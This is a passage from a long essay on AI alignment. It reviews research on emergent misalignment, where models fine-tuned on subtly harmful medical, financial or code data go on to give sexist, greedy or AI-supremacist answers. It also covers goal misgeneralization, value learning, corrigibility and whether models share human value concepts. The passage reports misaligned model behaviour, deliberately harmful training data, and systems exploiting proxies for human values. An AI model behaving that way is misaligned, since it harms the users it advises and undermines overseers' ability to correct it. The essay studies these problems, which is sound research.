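where the first term is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice and D is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on other subjects. With a large enough β, any change outside medicine costs more than it gains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow rule perfectly well, and ordinary training simply didn't find it.

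The researchers then compared the two solutions on the medical training data. To measure *efficiency*, they scaled each solution's change to the weights up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change, and its loss was still lower when each solution had its own best size. To measure *stability*, they mixed random noise y into the learned change x:

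$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y.$$

With noise at ε = 0.6, 80 percent of the original change remains. Adding noise raised the narrow solution's loss faster than the general one's. When the penalty was removed and training continued, the narrow model reverted to general misalignment. For a change of the same size, the general solution also affected the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

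The general solution's lower loss complicates this example, because it means the two rules did not fit the data equally well. In principle they should, since a model that gives bad advice only on medicine should do as well on medical examples as one that gives bad advice on everything. But a real network has to implement the condition "if the question is medical", and it may do so imperfectly. Suppose the general solution has a loss of 1.00 nats on every example, while the narrow one has a loss of 0.98 on 99 percent of them and 4.6 on the remaining 1 percent, where it wrongly falls back on good advice. The narrow solution then has a lower loss on almost every example but a higher average loss, 1.016 nats.

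This explanation is not obviously right, since language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The origin of the data may also matter. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under instructions to be subtly harmful, so "the writer means harm" is a short and accurate description of where they came from.

### How much of the effect lies in the data

Three papers from the summer of 2026 question how general the general solution is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives to that solution by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that behaved much better than another model with the same or higher training loss. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but Zhang and colleagues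 can't tell whether their runs all found the same solution or several equally bad ones.

A simple statistical model used a language model's internal activity on each question before narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterward, and it accounted for between 20 and 50 percent of the variation. So part of the outcome was already present in the language model's learned prior. But the same language model misbehaved on different questions when it was fine-tuned on different narrow datasets, so the prior alone did not decide the outcome.

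One of their controls is hard to reconcile with any account based on a concept of evil. They fine-tuned some models on the most upvoted real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and others on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the bad behaviour by overwriting earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

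*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training examples. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training question in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best layer.

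Their tests of format are more informative. They rewrote the medical advice as computer code with the same content, rewrote insecure code as advice, and also changed the format of a dataset of odd aesthetic tastes. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. It also changed what the model learned internally. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different datasets acquire nearly the same *misalignment direction*, with cosine similarities above 0.8. This direction is the average difference in the model's internal activity between bad and good answers. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in the model Olmo, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

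The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent. If both models had used one variable for bad conduct, both removals should have lowered the rate.

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt an evil character. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* lists several studies based on this idea. One found a sparse autoencoder feature for an "evil persona" that was strongly active in misaligned models. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between a question's distance from the insecure-code data and how evil the answer was.

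| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

A question's distance from the training data predicted bad behaviour in all four fine-tuned models, which one would not expect from a character who is evil about everything. But in Olmo, distance predicted the behaviour of the model told to be evil just as well, so the contrast between fine-tuned models and those told to be evil doesn't hold everywhere. A fine-tuned model could also be more likely to adopt an evil character on questions that resemble its training data, which would produce the same correlation.

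Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether misalignment lasts. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers equalised the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and depends on surface features of the data. They did reproduce the initial misalignment, so their results are stronger evidence against claims that it can be removed this way than against the effect itself. They tested only one base model.

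### A learned prior, and whose concept it is

Architecture alone can't explain emergent misalignment, because nothing in a transformer with random weights connects bad medical advice with contempt for women. The connection has to come from earlier training, so the bias is at least partly a learned prior. Zhang and colleagues' predictions from earlier activity support this, as does the general solution's large effect on pretraining text.

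Architecture may still affect how easily a small change in weights can switch on a broad pattern of behaviour. To separate the effects of architecture and training text, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same text, and one architecture on different texts. One of those texts could be a collection in which bad medical advice comes only from honest mistakes. Soligo and colleagues list the lack of pretraining experiments as a limitation. They also say that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether these measures can predict how a new model will generalise.

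The natural abstraction hypothesis raises the question of whether models share a concept of bad conduct with one another and with people. The effect appears in models from several developers, and the misaligned answers fall into types that people recognise at once, such as greed, sexism and a wish for AI to rule. A learner that categorised behaviour in an entirely alien way would be unlikely to group these together. But the models all learned from human writing, in which villains tend to be bad in several ways at once. They would produce the same grouping whether they had found a natural category of conduct or only learned a literary one.

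The category's boundary also seems to differ from the human one. People distinguish a careless doctor from a cruel one, and few would expect either to start praising tyrants. Soligo comments that models' concept of misalignment generalises at a higher level than people would expect, and the failed survey supports that. Li and colleagues' results point to a difference in the other direction, because the same bad advice had much less effect when it was written as code, which shouldn't matter to anyone's idea of harm. On this evidence, the models have something that overlaps with the human concept of bad conduct but is broader across subjects and more sensitive to format.

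### Ways to resolve the ambiguity

The most direct remedy is to add examples that separate the candidate rules. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place, but a designer has to think of moving the coin to use this remedy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that an agent can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is specified correctly, as it was here.

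A computer can do some of that thinking. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to label the training data correctly, but the heads also have to differ on a second set of examples, which come from the new setting and have no labels. Apart from an optional term that stops a head from giving every example the same label, training minimises

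$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j),$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one head's answers on the unlabelled examples reveal about another's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could then copy the other's cue and give the opposite answer. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the head that does best on these becomes the model.

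The test used photographs in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The score was each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Two networks trained separately in the usual way scored 34.8 percent. Letting a person choose the better of them raised the score only to 36.0 percent, because both had the same bias and had learned the same cue. The two-headed network, with 16 labels, scored 82.4 percent.

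The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting in which the cues conflict, such as photographs of water birds on land. It also needs people who can recognise the right answer and at least one head that has learned the right rule. On photographs of celebrities' faces, its accuracy for the hardest group was only 55 percent. A competing method reached 81 percent when its designers could tune it with labels that identified the groups, and 41 percent when they could not.

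Inductive bias still matters, because it determines which alternatives the heads find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested this method and a similar one and found that both depended heavily on the architecture and the pretraining. Adding more heads to a network with the second-best bias did not make it match the best. When unlabelled examples are scarce, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains for the worst of the settings that the few available examples make plausible. This helps only if those settings include the one that occurs.

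In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the agent that runs past the coin. Their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in new places. Their algorithm compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person then chose the coin goal from two pictures, each showing success at one of the goals, which supplied one bit of information.

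| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (percent) |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4 |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7 |

The ordinary agent did little better than one that just moved right, which suggests that it mostly hit the coin by accident. With the chosen goal, the agent did better but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and was tested only in this environment, so Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have shown that the problem is solvable goes well beyond their evidence.

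One bit was enough because there were only two candidates. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong gives an example with many more. Suppose each training image has either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of candidate rules. The unlabelled images determine which of these a person is asked about. If the two digits vary separately in those images, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates. Images in which half-digits vary separately would suggest others.

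A penalty like the one on medical advice works without new labels, but its designer must know which generalisation to prevent and be able to supply text from the contexts where it would appear. The penalty can also hide the generalisation without preventing it. When the researchers used a smaller β, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but general misalignment appeared when the learned change in weights was scaled up. These models had learned the general rule in a weakened form that the usual test did not detect. The penalty also holds a model to its earlier behaviour, so it helps only where that behaviour was right.

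Soligo and colleagues also mention an easier remedy, *inoculation prompting*. Trainers tell the model to give bad answers during fine-tuning, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. One plausible reason this works is that the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so the model can learn to produce them with less change to its general behaviour.

### When nobody has the answer yet

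All these remedies require someone to know what the concept should cover, and in a new kind of situation nobody may know. Armstrong calls the breakdown of a concept's old features *model splintering*, and the search for its best successor *concept extrapolation*. A concept may have one clear successor, as mass and energy do in most of modern physics, or it may have several. The everyday idea of temperature has one successor in physics, where it relates energy to entropy, and another in neuroscience, which studies how hot or cold a person feels. Both are valid, and which one a thermostat should follow depends on what the thermostat is for.

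Armstrong hopes that good candidates will usually be simple enough to find. Suppose a system learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal that fits best is to produce more such videos, since they are all it has seen. But "people out in the world are happy" is also fairly simple for a system with a good model of the world, and far simpler than a rule about share prices that happens to fit. If so, a person could reject the first candidate and accept the second. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he hasn't proved it, and that his formal framework contains cases where there are too many candidates and the consequences of a wrong choice are too severe.

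His favourite success is the moral path from "all men are created equal" in 1776 to votes for women, which he sees in retrospect as relatively straight. But if a system had asked the men who signed that sentence whether "men" included women in this sense, they would probably have given the answer their descendants rejected.

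## Whether prediction fixes value concepts

A system that could predict exactly what the signers of the Declaration of Independence would have said about votes for women would know something true about those men, but its predictions could not settle whether women ought to have had the vote. Discussions of whether AI systems will learn "human values" often fail to distinguish between what people would say is right, what is right, and the ordinary things people care about.

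*Valued objects* are things like trees, friends and houses. *People's values* are facts about people, and an anthropologist could describe those values accurately without sharing them. *What would be good* covers what ought to happen, including when people are undecided or wrong.

Wentworth claims only that the objects people value are natural abstractions. People want things in the world, not just the impression of having them. Someone who hopes a friend is well wants more than convincing forged letters saying so. But "friend" is a mind's summary of an enormous number of atoms. If the hope is about anything outside the person's head, that summary has to match some structure in the world, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions supply it. He is agnostic about whether people's values are themselves a natural abstraction. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely candidates, though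 he isn't very confident, and he accepts that they may be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

Wentworth had been bolder in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which he later said had blurred this distinction. The essay starts with a case in which prediction alone doesn't supply even the concept of a tree. A simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees will do, but an engineer who wanted to preserve the trees would still need a rule for finding them among the molecules. Wentworth calls this rule the *embedding* of the concept. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to work with summaries, and researchers often find a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

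Wentworth expected much the same for values. He suggested that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of a human should include values as one component. He gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. The comparison with trees is a little generous, because a person's values, unlike a tree's branching pattern, can't be seen in a photograph. They show only in behaviour, mixed up with habits and mistakes.

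Values could also be natural in a weaker sense. A distant civilisation would probably have the concept of a sphere before it met us, but it would have no concept of the human body's shape until it began dealing with people and needed one. Human values are probably more like the shape of a body. Training a system on human writing therefore gives it a reason to model those values, but not to adopt them.

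### Yudkowsky's reflective concepts

Wentworth set out his disagreement with Yudkowsky in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he cited Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that an AI system's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If Yudkowsky were right, Wentworth wrote, nearly every technical hope for alignment would fail. A system couldn't follow instructions faithfully, because it couldn't faithfully translate the words into its own concepts. A system that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own idea of a human. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right about this.

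Yudkowsky's answer was milder than the statement from 2022. He expects an AI system's concepts to match ours to a noticeable degree where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for *reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them.

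His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI system may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, with no general notion of "easy". He considers both human values and *corrigibility* (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective. He thinks people tend to miss this because they mistake the boundary for a feature of the things themselves.

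Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system at the concept its builders intend, even if the system has that concept. He suspects this doubt accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that they hardly differ on this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either and hopes other methods will.

One participant answered that people's internal workings are part of the environment for any system that has to predict people. People behave enough like agents with goals that treating them as such saves a predictor a lot of computation. The same participant thought, with less confidence, that a predictor would also model the values people are heading towards. For example, some idea of what a young cousin will come to care about helps in predicting how the cousin will grow up. Another participant objected that the goals people act on differ greatly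 from the values they profess. But professed values also affect behaviour, so a good predictor would benefit from modelling both.

This reply is strong, and it resembles the earlier proposal to put two programs with different goals on the same board so that each has to learn the other's concepts. It is weaker when there is nobody to predict. While a human overseer is present, even a system that thinks entirely in quantum fields can work out whether the overseer will say yes. Once it acts without an overseer, "would a human accept this?" no longer refers to an event it could observe, and it has to use whatever stand-in it learned. A defender answered that a system trained on philosophers' books would have had plenty of practice at inferring opinions from its model of a philosopher. But that practice covers opinions that somebody wrote down, and a kind of plan that no one has ever considered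 is closer to the banana plant example.

Wentworth gave his fuller answer a year and a half after the exchange. He immediately agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but at first couldn't see why that mattered. He supposed that Yudkowsky was used to beginners who imagine AI systems as people. Wentworth thought "easy for a human to understand" could still be a natural concept for predicting humans, even for a nonhuman mind. The system would have the concept in its model of people and use it very differently from someone choosing which book to read. Engineers could rely on the concept for alignment as long as they didn't expect the system to "magically care" about it.

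He also doubted that the first uses of a powerful system would need many reflective concepts. He would want it for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded humans (simulations of particular people's brains), and he usually didn't picture giving it instructions in ordinary language.

Wentworth now suspects that only Yudkowsky's description of corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky asks what an AI system that knew it was prone to errors would want from a second system it was building. Answering that takes a lot of self-reflection, but the answer would be a particular way of behaving, which someone might be able to describe directly. Wentworth thinks this behaviour overlaps heavily with the way an agent treats a goal that is only a means to something else.

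His answer defends the view that prediction can produce a concept of people's values, but it also concedes, more than its tone suggests, that a system can have the concept without being motivated by it. The disagreement is then mostly about whether we can point systems at concepts, which Yudkowsky doubts, as Yudkowsky suspected it would be.

### Easy to understand, marriage and pain

The phrase "easy to understand" doesn't specify the reader. A system that assumed, without saying so, that it was the reader might call a 10,000-line proof easy. Adding "for a fourteen-year-old" mostly fixes this, because there is plenty of evidence about what fourteen-year-olds find easy, including exam results, reading times and the questions pupils ask. But naming a reader isn't enough when no human could follow the text. The system could then explain only a simplified version, and someone would have to judge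 whether the simplification was fair.

A participant who asked for examples was told that "appealing" is reflective and that "marriage", "apple" and "gluon" are not. Someone else disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may hold that two people were never married, while most of their friends would say they had been. So the boundary depends on how much weight a speaker gives to religion, law and custom. But these standards are all public, so a predictor can learn each one and who tends to use it.

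A further comment generalised this to every reflective concept, on the grounds that each can be rewritten to refer to facts about the speaker, so a system that knows the speaker well enough can apply it. If so, marriage and "appealing" differ only in degree. A few facts about a person settle which standard of marriage they use, but predicting what they'll find appealing might take a great many. The extra facts make the concept more complex, so by the earlier arithmetic a learner needs more data to prefer it over a cruder substitute.

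Pain is the most useful test of the three. Someone born unable to feel pain can still learn which injuries hurt other people, because grimaces, cries, flinching and requests for painkillers each indicate pain. Pain in humans is highly redundant by the standard of the natural latent theorems. Such a person has the predictive concept but doesn't use it as everyone else does, to pull their own hand off the stove. Wentworth expects an AI system to be in much the same position.

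The signs of pain nearly always occur together in humans, but other creatures can have some without the others. An octopus cannot grimace, and a simulated person might cry out without any of the chemistry that accompanies pain in humans. Data about humans therefore give little help in deciding which signs matter in these cases, and the decision depends partly on why people care about pain.

### Smiling faces

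Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Magical Categories* (2008), against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely not make a mistake obvious to any human.

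Yudkowsky answers that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine whether to classify them together. A superintelligence can easily see that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile, but the smile of someone with a badly burned face also differs from a typical human smile, and we would want to include it. Suppose the training set contains three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and a boat labelled negative. Two rules can both fit these labels and disagree about whether the molecular smiley is a smile. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else.

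So far this is ordinary underdetermination, but the essay also explains where the preferred boundary comes from. The label reflects a purpose that isn't in the picture. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley because he knows what he wants the machine to do. If he were sorting paintings, he would accept the *Mona Lisa* as smiling, although she is only paint.

New cases can also raise considerations that affected no earlier label, as heart transplants did for the definition of death. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so a machine could not learn what to do about her from pictures of living and dead people from that time.

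Critics have since pointed out that a current language model gives the answer Hibbard wanted when asked about molecular smiley faces. They add that the huge number of possible concepts proves little, because real networks are much more likely to learn some than others. The experiments on simplicity support this second point. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected a capable system to know what people would say, and that the danger was in what it would pursue.

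This supports each side only in part. The essay describes the central problem as communicating category boundaries, and on that point it now looks too pessimistic. But language models learned from a huge amount of writing about what people want, while Hibbard's machine would have learned from labelled faces and voices. Their training data probably also included discussions of the molecular smileys, so the question is a poor test of how they handle a new case.

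The essay ends with a failure that no improvement in the concept would prevent. A machine that understood human smiles perfectly and aimed to produce them would do best by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles, but people value smiles mostly for what they usually indicate.

### Preferences and mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do, which seems a better source of evidence than pictures of their face. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't succeed without assumptions that no amount of behaviour supplies.

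They describe a person as two parts. A *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A *planner* p turns wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The argument has four premises.

1. Observation reveals π and nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, so there are no further experiments to run.
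2. Every reward function is compatible with π, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and does π regardless.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than these.

The second premise alone makes acting on a guess dangerous. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

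For the third premise, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd explanations.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Does π whatever the reward | Always zero | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing π, otherwise 0 | Wants exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing π, otherwise 0 | Hates everything they do, and always errs |

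A short program can build each of these three explanations from π, and any correct explanation has to contain enough information to produce π. In a reasonable programming language, the three are therefore close to the minimum length. Any explanation (p, R) also has a negated version, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and gets every decision backwards. Reversing the two signs adds only a few bits to the length.

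The fourth premise is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are informal. One is that a reasonable explanation has to specify which regularities in behaviour are mistakes. People offer more money for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and more for chocolate that tastes better. Predicting these offers requires both facts, but not the judgement that only the first reflects a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that such judgements draw on more than the behaviour.

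One critic replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. Nobody draws that conclusion about physics. If brains really do contain something like wants and biases, the reasonable account of a person might also be the shortest one, with the three absurd explanations slightly longer. Armstrong replied that two bits of information are enough to exclude those three, but that slightly less absurd ones would take their place, and that the mirror image remains in any case.

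The critic is right that the fourth premise is unproven, but the mirror image is harder to dismiss. It adds a redundant double negation, which leaves every prediction the same. In physics, it wouldn't matter which version we had, but here a machine that tries to satisfy the negated reward would do the reverse of what it should.

This problem is closer to the drifting universe than to the banana plant, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, whereas one more photograph could resolve the banana plant case. The natural latent theorems don't help either, because R and −R carry the same information. If Alice stored R and Bob stored −R, they would be in perfect agreement by the theorems' standard.

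### Assumptions that would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often match. Behaviour and simplicity alone can't produce such judgements, so people must share further assumptions about what counts as a sensible desire or an approximately rational choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set would be enough.

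*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how an observer's assumptions affect what it can infer about a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, then behaviour reveals the person's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how the alternatives rank. The observer can infer much more by assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, where people choose better options more often, according to a fixed formula. The error in the inferred rewards then has a limit, which depends on how often the person visited each situation.

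Even that assumption needs care. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' methods with those of computer scientists, gives a trivial estimate that always fits:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

If someone picks tea 80 percent of the time and coffee 20 percent, rewards of −0.22 for tea and −1.61 for coffee reproduce those choices perfectly, but they might be useless for predicting what happens when the café moves or the prices change. Experiments that change people's surroundings can narrow down which reward functions fit. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits, so an observer doesn't always need to find the right one.

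*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward. A system could learn from these tasks how people err, then use that to infer rewards that are unknown. This assumes that people err in the same way in both settings, which might not be true if, for example, the known tasks are games and the unknown ones are decisions in a marriage. No model of human error will be exactly right, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly or badly wrong rewards.

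Language models may learn normative assumptions that nobody deliberately supplied. Novels, advice columns and court judgements are full of claims about what someone really wanted and how they went wrong. A model can't predict such text well without learning how people make these claims. The mirror-image interpretation, in which a person who eats lunch hates food and fails to avoid it, fits such text poorly because hardly anyone describes people that way.

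That would give a model the values people attribute to one another, which is much more than behaviour alone provides. The model would also inherit the inconsistencies in those attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong adds, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that attributing preferences in order to satisfy them is a different task from attributing them in order to predict. A predictor does not need to decide which of someone's inconsistent reports should count.

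### Whether cruelty has a shape

Philosophers have a related argument about evaluative words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* distinguishes *thin* concepts, such as right and bad, from *thick* ones, such as kind, courageous and cruel. In 1981 John McDowell suggested that the things such a concept applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could state in purely descriptive terms. Others later called this *shapelessness*. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations. A spinal tap hurts more than any of these but usually isn't cruel.

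McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some descriptive way, but he argued that this doesn't require cruel acts to share a descriptive pattern. Someone who didn't grasp what cruelty is might memorise any number of examples and still be unable to tell whether the next act is cruel. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split into a description and an evaluation has to accept that they are shapeless in this way.

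Applied to machine learning, the argument would run as follows. No descriptive similarity unites cruel acts, so a learner restricted to descriptive features can't extend the concept of cruelty to new cases. Training on prediction gives a learner only descriptive features, so it can't produce that concept.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, criticises the first two steps, though he is writing about ethics, not machines. He finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know. The difficulty of applying a concept to new cases is real, but he argues that it isn't specific to evaluation. "Painful" isn't an evaluative word on his account, yet nobody can say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. Philosophers have struggled to define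 even "horse" and "red" in other terms. In biology, an anatomical structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes change.

If Väyrynen is right, the argument is much weaker against machines, because networks learn to recognise horses without a definition. The argument's third step is also false of language models. Their training text includes many sentences in which people who understood the word "cruel" used it, whereas McDowell's outsider has only descriptions.

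Withholding chocolate from a child who longs for it may be cruel, or kind if her teeth are at risk, or unkind if someone has just hurt her feelings. A concept with many such reversals may have a descriptive shape that takes very long to write down. Philosophers wouldn't call it shapeless, because shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle. The practical difficulty is that a learner with finite data would still tend to favor a shorter description that works in the common cases.

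### What each alignment hope needs

*Alignment by default* is the possibility that ordinary methods produce an aligned system. In Wentworth's version, a network first learns to predict the world and acquires a simple variable for people's values. Developers then train it on human ratings or something similar. Ratings are a proxy for what people value, and a system that learned to maximise the proxy exactly would exploit its flaws. But the network already has a variable for values, and using it may be the easiest way to score well.

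Here a learned prior helps the developers. Emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning can attach behaviour to a broad concept that a model already has, though in that case the concept was the wrong one. The ratings have to be accurate enough to favour the variable for values, but noisy enough that the system doesn't gain by modelling the raters instead. Wentworth conceded that no level of quality might satisfy both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance, assuming that the variable exists. His main worry was that developers would keep whichever systems looked aligned. He gave the whole path about a 10 percent chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

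He has since placed more hope in *retargeting the search*. This method depends on a capable system containing a general procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, with the goal as one of its inputs. Engineers with good enough tools for reading the network would find this procedure and the variable for the concept they want, then connect the variable to the goal input. They would not have to rely on training to point the system at the concept. Critics doubt that real systems will have one such procedure. They also note that the method needs very good tools, while other schemes benefit even from weak ones.

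| Hope | What the system must represent | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for science and engineering | Valued objects | People choose tasks that are safe to complete |
| Alignment by default | People's values | Training uses that variable and not the raters' habits |
| Retargeting the search | Whatever the engineers choose as the goal | The search exists, and engineers can find it and the goal |
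| Letting a system pursue what would be good | People's values, and a way to get from them to what would be good | People accept that way of deciding |

An engineer who retargets a system to make a stronger alloy needs only a concept of the alloy, but one who wants the system to satisfy human values may find several variables that could qualify, including what people do, what they say they want, and what they would endorse after long reflection. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes that some of these are more natural than others, because more learning algorithms favour them, and that learners will tend to share a minimal model of what the candidates have in common. A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the system would then learn a concept other than the values one would want it to pursue.

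Prediction supplies no separate variable for what would be good. The nearest substitute is a forecast of what people would endorse after reflection, and two people who reflect in different company might end up endorsing different things. Wentworth's preference for science and engineering tasks avoids most of this problem, but anyone who asks for a faithful upload of a person still has to decide which of that person's features the copy must keep.

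## How far people and language models agree on value concepts

A forecast of what people would endorse can be unclear if it uses words like "cruel" or "fair", which two people may understand slightly differently. Researchers can test much of premise 5, the claim that many of the concepts alignment needs are rare, value-laden or used off-distribution. They can check how well ordinary text covers value concepts, whether people share them, and whether models from different teams apply them in the same way.

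### How much people share

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 Americans online and assigned each one a target, either a common animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88 percent of the time. A statistical model sorted the participants into groups with similar answers, allowing for that inconsistency and starting with a bias toward few groups. With about 90 people per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people picked at random had a 14 to 70 percent chance of being in the same group for an animal, and 13 to 33 percent for a politician.

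The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They usually guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues report that different people's answers agreed 50 percent of the time on average, with a range of 33 to 62 percent across concepts, but these figures are hard to interpret. If a fraction p of a large group picks the first of two options, a random pair of people matches with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so 33 percent can't be an ordinary rate of matching answers. The groups are better evidence, but they concern similarity, and two people can disagree about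 whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches.

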